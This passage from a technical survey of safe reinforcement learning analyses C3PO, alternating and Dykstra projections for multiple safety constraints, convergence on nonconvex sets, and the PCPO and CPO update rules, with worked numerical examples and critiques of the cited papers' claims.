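C-TRPO's updates require a lot of computation, and its divergence is undefined once the policy is unsafe. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) propose C3PO, a related method that requires less computation. It is based on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits each update by clipping the changes in action probabilities.

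The *central path* is the sequence of policies $\pi_t$ that maximise

$$J(\pi)-\frac1t\,D_\Phi(\pi,\pi_0)$$

as $t$ grows from zero. It starts at the initial policy $\pi_0$ and approaches the best safe policy through the inside of the safe set. For a numerical case, suppose the robot always enters and initially never takes the risk, and use only the barrier $-\log m$. The return is $1+q$ and the solution is $q=0.16-1/(t+6.25)$. At $t=10$ the robot takes the risk in about 9.8% of runs, at $t=100$ in 15.1%, and at $t=1000$ in 15.9%. A method with a fixed barrier stops somewhere along this path and loses some return, while one whose barrier keeps receding does not.

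Milosevic and colleagues argue that staying on the path also helps with nonconvexity. The safety boundary is curved in the space of a network's weights, and a policy that reaches it early may get stuck at a poor local optimum there. They illustrate this with a drawing but do not prove it.

C3PO lets the estimated cost rise by at most a fraction $w$ of the remaining margin in each update. It maximises

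$$A_r(\pi)-\kappa\max\{0,\;A_c(\pi)-\min(b,\,wb)\},$$

where $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the estimated changes in return and cost, $b$ is the current margin and $\kappa$ is the weight of the penalty. For increases in cost, this cap is equivalent to a bound on the barrier divergence with $\phi(m)=-\log m$. With $w=0.05$, their setting, a policy that always uses its full allowance needs about 14 updates to halve its margin. If the policy is unsafe, $b$ is negative and the minimum is $b$ itself, so the penalty disappears only when the estimated cost falls all the way back to the limit. This replaces C-TRPO's separate recovery rule.

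In a convex problem, a large enough $\kappa$ gives the same solutions as a hard constraint. Milosevic and colleagues use $\kappa=30$. With a neural network, a large enough gain in return can outweigh this finite penalty.

They tested C3PO on the same eight tasks, again with five seeds, and reported these final results beside those of C-TRPO:

| Task | C-TRPO return | C-TRPO cost | C3PO return | C3PO cost |
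|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,019 | 13.2 | 3,043 | 15.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,841 | 12.1 | 2,458 | 13.3 |
| Humanoid | 5,746 | 12.2 | 5,389 | 1.2 |
| Hopper | 1,621 | 17.7 | 1,674 | 9.9 |
| CarButton | 1.1 | 34.0 | 2.3 | 53.4 |
| PointGoal | 19.3 | 23.3 | 23.8 | 37.9 |
| RacecarCircle | 29.5 | 20.2 | 25.9 | 5.0 |
| PointPush | 1.0 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 20.2 |

C3PO keeps its cost within the limit on six tasks. It gets higher returns on CarButton and PointGoal but violates the limit on both, with a cost more than twice the limit on CarButton. It has a clear advantage on PointPush, where it is safe and gets a higher return. On HalfCheetah, Humanoid and RacecarCircle, both C3PO and C-TRPO are safe, but C3PO gets a lower return. Milosevic and colleagues conclude that early safety can improve the final return, citing training curves they describe as hand-picked, but the full table gives this conclusion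 only mixed support.

The two papers also report different results for C-TRPO itself. Its final cost on PointGoal is 29.6 in the first, above the limit of 25, and 23.3 in the second, below it. With five seeds per task, a difference of a few points between two methods is weak evidence that one is safer, but C3PO's cost of 53.4 on CarButton is too far above the limit for variation between seeds to explain.

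## Meeting several safety requirements by alternating projections

A policy often has to meet several requirements at once. A delivery robot, for example, may have separate limits on collisions, speed and battery use. Finding the nearest policy that meets all of them can be hard even when each limit alone is easy to project onto. The *method of alternating projections* uses only the easy projections. It projects onto the first set, projects the result onto the second, and starts again after the last set. For two sets $A$ and $B$, one round is

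$$x_{k+1}=P_B\big(P_A(x_k)\big).$$

*Convergence Analysis of Alternating Projection Method for Nonconvex Sets* (Zhu and Li, 2019) traces the method to John von Neumann, who proved that it converges for two subspaces (flat sets through the origin, such as lines and planes). Aronszajn then showed that the angle between the subspaces determines how fast the method converges, and in 1965 Bregman extended the convergence result to closed convex sets that share a point. According to *Most Iterations of Projections Converge* (2023), Halperin had by then extended von Neumann's result to any finite number of subspaces, projected onto in a fixed, repeating order.

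### How the angle sets the speed

When two lines cross at an angle $\theta$, projecting a point of one line onto the other multiplies its distance from the crossing by $\cos\theta$, so a round of two projections multiplies it by $\cos^2\theta$. At 60 degrees this factor is 1/4, and the distance falls a thousandfold in 5 rounds. At 10 degrees the factor is 0.97, and the same reduction takes about 226 rounds. At 1 degree it takes almost 23,000.

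Linearised cost limits are half-spaces, and the relevant angle for two of them is the angle between the directions in which the costs rise. If that angle is at most 90 degrees, correcting the second cost never raises the first, so one round meets both limits. If it is larger, each correction partly undoes the other. At 170 degrees, the safe region is a wedge 10 degrees wide, and the method can be as slow as it is for two lines that meet at 10 degrees.

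Such conflicts arise in *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026), which trains simulated balls, cars and drones to circle a point, with one cost for moving faster than a speed limit and another for moving slower than 60% of it. Lowering one cost tends to raise the other.

Convergence is even slower when the sets only touch. Suppose one set is the horizontal axis and the other is the disc of radius 1 around $(0,1)$, which meet only at the origin. If the projections start from $(1,0)$, the point after $n$ rounds is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ from the origin, so reducing the distance by a factor of a thousand takes about a million rounds.

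Kruger (2017), in *About intrinsic transversality of pairs of sets*, gives the exact condition for fast convergence with two convex sets. There must be a constant $\alpha>0$ such that, for every point $x$,

$$\alpha\, d(x,A\cap B)\le\max\{d(x,A),\,d(x,B)\},$$

where $d$ is the distance from a point to a set. The error then shrinks at least by a fixed factor per round, which is called *linear convergence*, and without such an $\alpha$ it does not. The disc and the axis fail the test. The point $(0.01,0)$ is on the axis and only 0.00005 from the disc, but it is 0.01 from the nearest common point, 200 times as far. Small violations of each requirement are therefore weak evidence that a policy meeting all of them is nearby.

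### A common point is not the nearest one

Suppose the two requirements are $y\le0$ and $x+y\le0$, and the starting point is $(2,1)$. Projecting onto the first half-plane gives $(2,0)$. Projecting this onto the second gives $(1,-1)$, which satisfies both requirements, so the method stops. But $(1,-1)$ is 2.24 from the start, and the safe point $(0.5,-0.5)$ is closer, at 2.12. Projecting onto the second half-plane first gives $(0.5,-0.5)$ in one step.

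In 1983 Dykstra published a modification that finds the nearest point in either order. For each set it stores a *correction*, the displacement that the last projection onto that set removed. Before projecting onto the set again, it adds the correction back, so a push that later turns out to be unnecessary can shrink or disappear. Both corrections start at zero:

| Round | Set | Point plus correction | Projection | New correction |
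|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $y\le0$ | $(2,1)+(0,0)=(2,1)$ | $(2,0)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| 1 | $x+y\le0$ | $(2,0)+(0,0)=(2,0)$ | $(1,-1)$ | $(1,1)$ |
| 2 | $y\le0$ | $(1,-1)+(0,1)=(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| 2 | $x+y\le0$ | $(1,0)+(1,1)=(2,1)$ | $(0.5,-0.5)$ | $(1.5,1.5)$ |

The first step moved the point down unnecessarily, because the second requirement already forces $y$ below zero. Round 2 undoes this move, and further rounds change nothing.

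The final corrections also prove that the answer is right. They add up to the whole displacement, $(2,1)=(0.5,-0.5)+(0,0)+(1.5,1.5)$, and each is either zero or perpendicular to the boundary of its own set and pointing outward. Their sum therefore satisfies the angle test for a projection onto the intersection. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) uses this argument. Boyle and Dykstra proved in 1986 that the method converges to the nearest point whenever closed convex sets have a point in common.

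For subspaces and *affine* sets (subspaces shifted away from the origin), the corrections have no effect, so the two methods coincide, as *On the finitary content of Dykstra's cyclic projections algorithm* (2023) points out. Equations such as the balance conditions on visit frequencies define affine sets. A safety limit is an inequality, so it usually needs the correction.

Dykstra's method can go many rounds without progress, which *On Dykstra's algorithm* (2020) calls stalling. Let $A$ be the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, let $B$ be the horizontal axis, and let the starting point be $(1,100)$. Projecting onto $A$ gives the corner $(1,1)$ and leaves a correction of $(0,99)$. Projecting onto $B$ then gives $(1,0)$. Adding the correction back gives $(1,99)$, which again projects to $(1,1)$, now with a correction of $(0,98)$. The method repeats the same two points for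 100 rounds, until the correction reaches zero, and then moves towards the common point $(0,0)$. Plain alternating projections start halving the error in the second round.

### The same correction for other distances

The method also works with Bregman divergences, where each step is a Bregman projection onto one set. *Iterative Bregman Projections for Regularized Transportation Problems* (2014) treats the KL case. If all the sets are affine, cycling through them leads to the KL projection onto their intersection. Otherwise the limit generally isn't the nearest point, and Dykstra's correction is needed again. KL projection rescales probabilities, so the correction is now a factor for each entry instead of a vector to add:

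$$x^{(n)}=P_{C_n}\big(x^{(n-1)}\odot q^{(n-L)}\big),\qquad q^{(n)}=q^{(n-L)}\odot\frac{x^{(n-1)}}{x^{(n)}}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of sets, $\odot$ and the fraction work entry by entry, and all factors start at 1.

Suppose a language model gives a harmless reply with probability 0.4, a rude one with 0.4 and a violent one with 0.2. Safety requirements limit the probability of violent replies to 0.1 and that of rude and violent replies together to 0.24. Projecting onto the first limit gives $(0.45,0.45,0.1)$, and projecting this onto the second gives about $(0.76,0.196,0.044)$. This meets both limits, so the plain method stops. However, the nearest safe distribution is $(0.76,0.16,0.08)$, which keeps the original 2 to 1 ratio of rude to violent replies. The corrected method reaches it in the second round. Someone who wants as few violent replies as possible may prefer the plain method's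 answer, but that answer comes from the order of the projections, not from a stated preference.

*Probabilistic classification from possibilistic data* (2026) also requires, for the KL version, that the sets share a point whose entries are all positive. An outright ban on a reply breaks this condition, because every permitted distribution then gives that reply zero probability. Removing the banned reply from the list before projecting solves the problem.

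### What policy-optimisation methods project onto

Papers on safe training often derive an update for one cost limit and then cite alternating projection methods to cover several. For several limits, Yang and colleagues propose alternating projections onto half-spaces, which converge to a point that meets all the linearised limits if there is one. Bregman's theorem does not cover the true safe set, which is generally nonconvex.

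Their worst-case bounds for a policy that already meets the limits also seem to hold for the extension, although the plain method may not find the nearest point. The bounds require the projected policy to be no further from the current policy than the unprojected one was. If the current policy lies in every half-space, no projection can move the new policy further from it, whatever the order of the projections.

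Lim and Yoo object to this use of sequential projections because the result depends on the order of the projections and because each projection shortens the step. If $\mu\ge0$ is the current policy's margin below a limit and $t$ is the amount by which the step exceeds that limit, both in units of the chosen distance, projection reduces the squared length of the step by $t(t+2\mu)$. The result does depend on the order, but exact projection also shortens the step. In the half-plane example, with the current policy at the origin and a proposed step of $(2,1)$, the plain method shortens the step from 2.24 to 1.41, and the exact projection shortens it to 0.71.

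The example also shows that the nearest safe step need not be the most rewarding one. If the predicted reward is $2x+y$, the plain method's step has a predicted reward of 1 and the nearest safe step has 0.5. The best safe step no longer than the original is about $(1.58,-1.58)$, which gives 1.58. Lim and Yoo compute this best safe step directly by maximising predicted reward within a trust region under all the linearised limits together, in coordinates that treat the limits symmetrically. In tests with narrow safe regions and strongly interacting limits, their method met every limit and lost about 21% of its return. The other methods lost between 13% and 49% and often violated limits. However, the baselines they describe do not include the method of Yang and colleagues, so their argument against it is geometric.

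Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) use Dykstra's algorithm less soundly in *ACPO*, a training method for long-run average costs. They bound how far one update can move a policy that currently violates several limits. The bound includes the largest of the distances needed to repair each violation separately, which they justify by a result that uses Dykstra's algorithm. The algorithm finds the nearest point that meets all the limits, but it does not bound the distance to that point. For example, $(1,1)$ is at distance 1 from each of the regions $x\le0$ and $y\le0$, but at distance 1.41 from the nearest point in both. When the limits form a narrow wedge, the ratio between these distances can be arbitrarily large. The bound is unaffected when there is only one limit, as in their experiments.

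*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Dykstra's method to train policies on tasks with a strict order of priority, such as avoiding collisions, then keeping in lane, then regulating speed. For each update, it finds the direction $d$ closest to the gradient of the least important task, subject to $g_i^\top d\ge0$ for every more important task $i$, where $g_i$ is that task's gradient. Each condition defines a half-space, and $d=0$ satisfies them all, so the sets are convex and always have a common point, as Dykstra's method requires. The implementation runs up to 20 times faster than general-purpose solvers and remains faster up to about 100 tasks.

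The guarantee applies to the direction, but a finite step along it can still lower a task's score. A step of size $\alpha$ changes the score of task $i$ by about $\alpha g_i^\top d$, and curvature can reduce this change by up to $\tfrac12\alpha^2L_i\|d\|^2$, where $L_i$ bounds the curvature. The score is therefore guaranteed not to fall only if $\alpha\le2g_i^\top d/(L_i\|d\|^2)$, which is the step-size condition in their convergence theorem. Whenever the projection changes the direction, it ends on the boundary of at least one half-space, where $g_i^\top d=0$, so the largest step this condition permits is zero. In practice the algorithm takes a positive step and accepts a small possible loss on the more important task.

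### Convergence without convexity

Alternating projections can work well on nonconvex sets. The earlier robot cannot tell the doorway from the room, so its probabilities of entering and of taking the risk must be equal. One set is the line $p=q$, and the other is the nonconvex safe set $pq\le0.16$. From $(1,1)$, the projection onto the safe set is $(0.8,0.2)$ or its mirror image. Both points project onto the line at $(0.5,0.5)$, and projecting back onto the safe set gives $(0.4,0.4)$, which lies in both sets.

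The theorems for nonconvex sets replace convexity with a condition on how the sets meet. A *normal* to a set at a point $z$ is a direction from which nearby outside points project back to $z$, or a limit of such directions at neighbouring points. Two sets cross *transversally* at $z$ if no normal of one is exactly opposite to a normal of the other:

$$N_X(z)\cap -N_Y(z)=\{0\}.$$

If each set is defined by a limit on a smooth cost and both limits are binding at $z$, the normals are the gradients of the two costs. If neither gradient is zero, transversality fails only if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so that no small change to the policy lowers both costs to first order.

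Lewis, Luke and Malick (2018) prove in *Local convergence for alternating and averaged nonconvex projections* that alternating projections converge linearly from a start near a common point of the sets if the sets cross transversally and one of them is *super-regular*. Super-regularity is an approximate, local form of the angle test. If $y$ is the projection of an outside point $u$, and $z$ is another point of the set, the angle at $y$ between the directions to $u$ and $z$ must not be much less than 90 degrees when all three points are close to the common point. Convex sets and smooth surfaces are super-regular, and so is the set defined by a limit on a smooth cost whose gradient is not zero.

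Drusvyatskiy and Lewis (2018), in *Inexact alternating projections on nonconvex sets*, give a short version of the argument. Start at a point $z$ of the super-regular set, project it to $x$ in the other set, and project $x$ back to $z'$. Transversality keeps the angle at $x$ above some fixed $\alpha$. Super-regularity makes the angle at $z'$ at least about 90 degrees. That leaves at most about $90^\circ-\alpha$ for the angle at $z$, and by the sine rule

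$$|z'-x|\;\lesssim\;\cos\alpha\;|z-x|.$$

The gap between the sets thus shrinks by a fixed factor, just as it does for two lines.

For a neural policy, super-regularity is plausible if the activation functions are smooth and the policy is stochastic, since the expected cost then usually varies smoothly with the weights. ReLU networks have kinks, which break super-regularity if they create an inward-pointing corner in the safe set. A tail-risk limit can also break it, because its safe set is a union of pieces that may meet in such corners. Nobody can rule out these corners everywhere in a large network, but one can at least estimate the cost gradients at a known safe policy and compare their directions.

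For more than two sets, Lewis and colleagues analyse *averaged projections*, which project the current point onto every set and take the mean of the results. They treat this as alternating projections between two sets in a larger space, where each point is a list of $m$ policies, one per requirement. One set contains the lists whose $i$-th policy meets requirement $i$, and the other contains the lists whose policies are all the same. The second set is a subspace and therefore super-regular, so the requirement sets only need to cross well. For smooth cost limits with nonzero gradients, crossing well means that some small change of the policy lowers every binding cost at once. Averaging is slower than alternating projections. For two lines at 60 degrees, it takes about 24 rounds instead of 5 to cut the distance to the intersection a thousandfold.

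*Transversality and alternating projections for nonconvex sets* (Drusvyatskiy, Ioffe and Lewis, 2016) shows that transversality is enough without super-regularity. Its proof is different and shows that the distance between the sets must fall by a definite amount as long as the line joining the current points is not nearly normal to both sets. The guaranteed rate is slower. For two lines at 10 degrees, the guarantee is about 906 rounds for a thousandfold reduction, four times the number actually needed.

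They also prove that transversality is typical for semi-algebraic sets, which are sets defined by polynomial conditions. Shifting one set by a random vector makes the two sets cross transversally at all their common points with probability 1. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, cost limits define semi-algebraic sets of action probabilities. With a softmax policy, the limits involve exponentials of the weights, but the results extend to a broader class of sets that allows exponentials.

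This offers limited reassurance, because after a random shift the sets may have no common point, or they may cross at a tiny angle. If the disc from the earlier example extends a millionth of its radius past the line, the two boundaries cross at 0.08 degrees. The crossing is transversal, but near it alternating projections take about 3.5 million rounds to reduce the error a thousandfold.

Another of their theorems needs no transversality. It applies to two closed semi-algebraic sets that have a common point, where one of the sets is bounded. If the method starts in one set and close enough to the other, the distance from the iterates to the set of common points goes to zero. Every point that the iterates keep returning to is therefore a common point. This is *subsequence convergence*, which is weaker than ordinary convergence because it does not rule out the iterates drifting forever among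 several common points. The theorem also gives no rate. Boundedness is easy to arrange, for instance by capping the size of the weights.

### Linearising the limits again in every round

All of these theorems assume exact projections, but nobody can project exactly onto the set of safe weights of a network. Drusvyatskiy and Lewis study an approximate version of alternating projections for a set $M$ given by smooth constraints and a second set $Q$ that is easy to project onto. Each round replaces the constraints with their tangent planes at the current point, projects onto the resulting polyhedron, and then projects onto $Q$.

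They prove that the error of the approximate projection is at most proportional to the square of the distance to $M$. Near the set, this error is negligible compared with the distance, so convergence remains linear. The repeated linearisation of the robot's cost in an earlier section is an example, since the excess over the limit shrank by a larger factor in each round.

The theorem has four conditions apart from a nearby start:

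- The constraints have continuous second derivatives.
- The gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent at the common point, meaning that none is a combination of the others.
- The projection onto $Q$ is unique near the common point.
- The two sets meet at a real angle there.

The condition on $Q$ holds if $Q$ is convex, for example a box of permitted weights. Independence fails if two requirements duplicate each other, such as two limits on nearly the same behaviour that bind at the same time. The angles between estimated gradients can reveal this, but noise can make dependent gradients look independent.

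The main drawback is that every round needs new gradients at the new point. For a policy, this means running it again, possibly while it is still unsafe. Yang and colleagues avoid the extra runs by linearising once per update and then projecting onto fixed half-spaces, but repeating these projections removes only the violation of the linearised limits, not the linearisation error.

### Starting near a common point

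The least practical condition is that the method must start near a point that all the sets share. For a neural policy, this means starting near a policy that meets every requirement, which nobody can check without already having such a policy. Drusvyatskiy and colleagues note that checking transversality also requires a known common point. Zhu and Li add that it is hard to tell whether two nonconvex sets intersect, and harder to find a starting point close enough to the intersection.

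The theorems are more useful if training begins from a policy that already meets all the requirements, such as a simple controller that engineers have verified. If a small update then breaks one of the requirements, alternating projections can repair it. But the proofs only show that some safe radius exists, not how large it is for a given network. Engineers can estimate it roughly by perturbing the weights of the known policy by a chosen amount, running the projections from many such starts, and counting how often they reach a policy that passes all the tests. If even a few starts fail, training steps of that size are too long to rely on the theorem. A test with no failures is encouraging but proves nothing about the untested directions.

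Zhu and Li prove convergence without this condition. For semi-algebraic sets, alternating projections converge from any starting point if the iterates stay bounded, one set satisfies a weakened form of the angle test, and projection onto the other does not greatly magnify small differences between iterates. The theorem also covers sets that do not intersect. However, the limit is only a *critical point* of the distance between the sets, which may be a pair of points, one in each set, that no small movement brings closer together. Such a pair can exist even if the sets intersect elsewhere.

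### A cycle that never ends

Let $A$ be the set of numbers with $x\le1$ or $x\ge4$, and let $B$ be the interval from 2 to 5. Every number from 4 to 5 lies in both sets. Starting from 1.5, the nearest point of $A$ is 1. The nearest point of $B$ to 1 is 2, and the nearest point of $A$ to 2 is 1 again, so the method alternates between 1 and 2 forever.

Every projection here is exact and both sets are fixed, so the oscillation comes entirely from the geometry. It is also stable, because the next projection goes to 4 instead of 1 only if a disturbance moves the point from 2 to beyond 2.5. Small random errors, such as the sampling noise in training that the next section covers, will not usually break the cycle.

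The local theorems hold in this example, but they only cover starting points that are close enough. Alternating projections succeed from any start within 1.5 of the common point 4. The theorem on bounded semi-algebraic sets applies to any start in $A$ whose distance to $B$ is less than 1. The point 1 is exactly 1 from $B$, and the method fails from there. We know these thresholds because we can see both sets in full.

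The same thing can happen to the two-choice robot with a single probability $p$. In the version where the danger is stopping in the middle of the room, the safe values are $p\le0.2$ and $p\ge0.8$. If the robot must also go on at least 40% of the time to be useful, so $p\ge0.4$, then projections starting from $p=0.45$ alternate between 0.2, which is too low to be useful, and 0.4, which is unsafe. They never reach a value such as $p=0.9$, which meets both requirements.

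Other variants of the method do not fix this. Averaged projections started at 1.5 stay there, because 1.5 is the mean of its two projections, 1 and 2. The run appears to have converged, but 1.5 is in neither set. Dykstra's method started at 1.4 cycles through the points 1, 2, 1, 2, 4, 2 forever. It reaches 4, which meets both requirements, but its stored corrections then move it away. An implementation should therefore test every intermediate point against all requirements and keep the first one that passes.

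### Telling a cycle from slow convergence

The most informative quantity to record is the gap, the distance between successive projections onto the two sets. In the plain method with exact projections, the gap never grows, because the previous point in a set remains a candidate for the next projection onto that set. The gap therefore converges. If its limit is zero, the violations vanish in the limit; otherwise, the run stalls without satisfying both requirements.

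The ratio of one gap to the next is a poor way to tell a cycle from very slow convergence, since it is close to 1 in both. Comparing the gap after $n$ rounds with the gap after $2n$ works better. For the disc that touches the axis, the gap is 0.0049 after 100 rounds and 0.0025 after 200, so it halves each time the number of rounds doubles. In the two-interval example, the gap is 1 after both 100 and 200 rounds. A gap that first falls and then levels off above zero also indicates a cycle.

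Bauschke and Noll (2013) prove in *On cluster points of alternating projections* that, if each set is a finite union of closed convex pieces, bounded iterates converge to a common point when the gap between successive iterates shrinks to zero. This covers safe sets made of finitely many polyhedra. They also show that the result can fail for more complicated sets, using a counterexample in which the iterates follow a spiral that winds around a circle in ever smaller steps. The gap goes to zero, but the total distance travelled is infinite and the iterates never converge. A policy in this situation would get ever closer to meeting its requirements while its behaviour kept changing, so recording the total distance as well as the gap is useful.

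When the pieces are convex, a cycle can prove that two of them have no common point. If the method alternates between the same two points $a$ and $b$, each is the projection of the other, and the angle test shows that a flat surface halfway between them separates the two pieces. In the example, this surface is the point 1.5, which separates $x\le1$ from the interval, so the search has to move to another piece. The proof doesn't cover the other pieces, so a cycle alone does not show that the requirements are incompatible. Convex sets with no common point also produce cycles, as *There is no variational characterization of the cycles in the method* (2011) describes.

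Dykstra's method needs a different check because a stall looks like a cycle. In the triangle example, the points $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ repeat for 100 rounds with a constant gap of 1, although the sets are convex and intersect. The stored correction for the triangle falls by 1 in every round. This shows that the run is still progressing and lets us predict when the stall will end. Running the plain method from the same start is another quick test, since it leaves those two points in the second round.

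If a run seems to be cycling, more rounds will not help, but a different starting point may. In the two-interval example, a start at 2.6 reaches 4 in one projection. A network has to restart far enough away to reach another piece of the safe set, where policies may behave very differently. The last projection guarantees only its own requirement, so if a run has to end before all the requirements hold, the most important one should come last.

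## Projecting the policy after each training update

A training method can update the policy to improve the reward, then project it back onto the safe set. The best-known such method is projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO). It modifies an earlier method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), which handles reward and safety in a single step.

### One step under two limits

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose each new policy by maximising its estimated return under two conditions. It must lie within a KL divergence $\delta$ of the current policy $\pi_k$ (the trust region), and its predicted cost must not exceed the limit $d$:

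$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_k,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d.$$

The cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following $\pi_k$ there, and $\rho_k$ gives the share of time that $\pi_k$ spends in each state. The prediction would be exact if it used the new policy's share of time in each state, but nobody knows those shares before running the new policy.

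Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably meets the true limit by adding $\beta\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ to the predicted cost. Here $\beta=\sqrt2\,\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value, across states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, $\beta$ is about 1,400. A policy 5 units below the limit could then move by a KL divergence of at most 0.000013, even if its predicted cost stayed the same. CPO drops this term because the steps would be too small, and relies on the trust region instead.

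In *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2020) split the limit on total cost into a separate condition for each state and project the weights onto linearised versions of these conditions. There are too many states to enforce every condition, so they average the conditions over sampled states. With a simple choice of allowance per state, this average is CPO's constraint, so the separate conditions add nothing and safety during training again depends on the approximation errors being small.

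### The two steps of PCPO

Yang and colleagues separate the two conditions. The reward step finds the policy $\pi_{k+1/2}$ with the best estimated return in the trust region and ignores cost. The projection step then finds the policy closest to $\pi_{k+1/2}$ whose predicted cost is within the limit. With linear approximations of return and cost and a quadratic approximation of KL, both steps together have a closed form:

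$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta H^{-1}g-\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\eta\,a^\top H^{-1}g+b}{a^\top L^{-1}a}\right)L^{-1}a,\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1}g}}.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\theta_k$ is the vector of current network weights.
- $g$ and $a$ are the gradients of the estimated return and the predicted cost.
- $b=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is the current excess over the limit, which is negative for a safe policy.
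- $H$ is the Fisher information matrix. A small change $\Delta$ in the weights changes the policy by a KL divergence of about $\frac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$.
- $L$ sets the distance for the projection. It equals $H$ for KL and the identity matrix for Euclidean distance.

The factor $\eta$ makes the reward step exactly as long as the trust region allows. The numerator of the fraction is the predicted excess of the cost over its limit after that step. If it is negative, the maximum is zero and the projection does nothing. Otherwise, the last term moves the weights just far enough to bring the predicted cost back to the limit. For a large network, $H$ is too big to invert, so Yang and colleagues approximate $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}a$ with an iterative solver.

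The constraint in Yang and colleagues' main text omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which their proof includes. With $\gamma=0.995$, implementing the update without this factor makes predicted changes in cost 200 times too small.

In the two-choice example, we can use $p$ and $q$ as the weights. The policy $(0.5,0.3)$ has a cost of 0.15 and a return of 0.65, with $g=(1.3,0.5)$ and $a=(0.3,0.5)$. The matrix $H$ has diagonal entries of 4 and 2.38. The second is smaller partly because the robot faces that choice in only half its runs. With $\delta=0.01$, the reward step leads to $(0.563,0.341)$ and a predicted cost of 0.189. From there, the KL projection gives $(0.546,0.292)$ and the Euclidean projection gives $(0.537,0.298)$. Both have a true cost just under 0.16, and their returns are 0.706 and 0.697.

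### The two distances stop at different policies

On the safety boundary, the KL version stops when $g$ is a positive multiple of $a$. There, any small change that raises the return also raises the cost, which is the usual first-order condition for a constrained optimum. The Euclidean version stops when $H^{-1}g$ is a positive multiple of $a$, which may be far from any optimum.

Suppose the robot starts at $(0.2,0.8)$, exactly on the limit. The KL version raises $p$ and lowers $q$. With small steps it moves toward the best safe policy, $(1,0.16)$, which has a return of 1.16. The Euclidean version lowers $p$ and raises $q$, so the return falls from the first step, and the policy settles near $(0.17,0.95)$ with a return of 0.33. In this version, the reward step and the correction use different distance measures, so the correction can lower the return by more than the reward step raised it.

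The example contradicts Yang and colleagues' claim that small Euclidean steps improve the return if no eigenvalue of $H$ exceeds 1. At $(0.2,0.8)$ the eigenvalues are 6.25 and 1.25. Using $3p$ and $3q$ as the weights reduces them to 0.69 and 0.14 without changing the policies that the method visits, so the return still falls. Their proof replaces $g^\top H^{-1}\Delta$ with $g^\top\Delta$, which is not valid when $H$ stretches some directions more than others.

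In the experiments, however, Euclidean projection kept the cost within the limit more reliably, while KL projection improved the reward more steadily. Yang and colleagues attribute Euclidean projection's greater reliability to errors in $H$, which can send the KL correction in a bad direction. The Euclidean version had the higher reward after about 2,250 updates on a task where a simulated four-legged "ant" moves in a circle, but the lower reward on one where a point robot gathers objects.

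### How much excess cost the guarantee permits

If the current policy is safe, the theorem for the KL version states that the next one satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

CPO has the same bound. With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, it allows the discounted cost to exceed the limit by up to 140. If the cost of every step is between 0 and 1, this guarantee rules out no policy, because the discounted cost can never be above $1/(1-\gamma)=100$.

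Yang and colleagues used a much smaller $\delta$ of 0.0001, but also discount factors closer to 1. For $\gamma=0.995$ and the same $\epsilon$, the permitted excess is 56, while the cost limits on their tasks ranged from 0.1 to 10. For $\gamma=0.999$, the excess is 1,413, which is again more than any policy could incur if each step costs at most 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, reducing the excess to 1 would require a $\delta$ of about 0.0000005.

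The bound is less pessimistic when $\epsilon$ is small, and $\epsilon$ shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one, because the old policy's average advantage is zero in every state. If the policy changes little everywhere, the excess is proportional to $\delta$ rather than $\sqrt\delta$. But the trust region limits only the average change over visited states, while $\epsilon$ is a maximum over all states, so a large change in one rarely visited state can keep $\epsilon$ large.

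### What the proof needs from convexity

Yang and colleagues derive the bound from the claim that projection is non-expansive. KL projection does not have this property in general, as the three-reply example showed. But the proof needs only that projection does not move the new policy further from the current one. This follows from the Pythagorean inequality if the constraint set is closed and convex and contains the current policy.

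The argument has a small gap because the trust region limits the KL divergence with the new policy first, while the inequality uses the opposite order. The proof treats the two as equal for small steps, but they can differ noticeably for rare actions. For example, raising an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.014 with the new policy first and 0.007 with the old policy first.

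The convexity assumption holds for the set of policies that meet the *predicted* limit, whatever the shape of the true safe set, because predicted cost is linear in the action probabilities. The excess term in the bound covers the difference between predicted and true cost. The one-step guarantee therefore still holds when the true safe set is nonconvex, although the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

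With neural networks, the closed-form update also linearises the cost in the weights, and the bound doesn't include this second error. Yang and colleagues' small-step argument holds for smooth costs, but they don't say how small $\delta$ must be for a given network. Their convergence theorem also assumes a single convex set throughout training, whereas the algorithm projects onto a new half-space at every update, so the theorem doesn't show that training a network converges, let alone to a good policy.

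### The original experiments

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on four tasks, running each setting five times and using networks with two small hidden layers. In *Gather*, an agent collects green apples but may pick up only a limited amount of red fruit. In *Circle*, it earns reward for following a wide circle but must stay within a narrower region. In *Grid*, it controls traffic lights to keep traffic moving, but no light may stay red for more than seven seconds. In *Bottleneck*, it steers automated cars through a merge without holding up human drivers for more than ten seconds.

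Averaged over the tasks, PCPO had 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and about 15% more reward than the best methods of the time. Its advantage over CPO was largest for the point robot, where it had 66 times less violation on *Circle* and 15 times less on *Gather* at equal reward.

Nonconvexity may not be the only reason violations were slightly worse on the traffic tasks. The cost limit on both was zero, so a policy could have no safety margin, and every error in the wrong direction became a violation.

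### Constrained update projection

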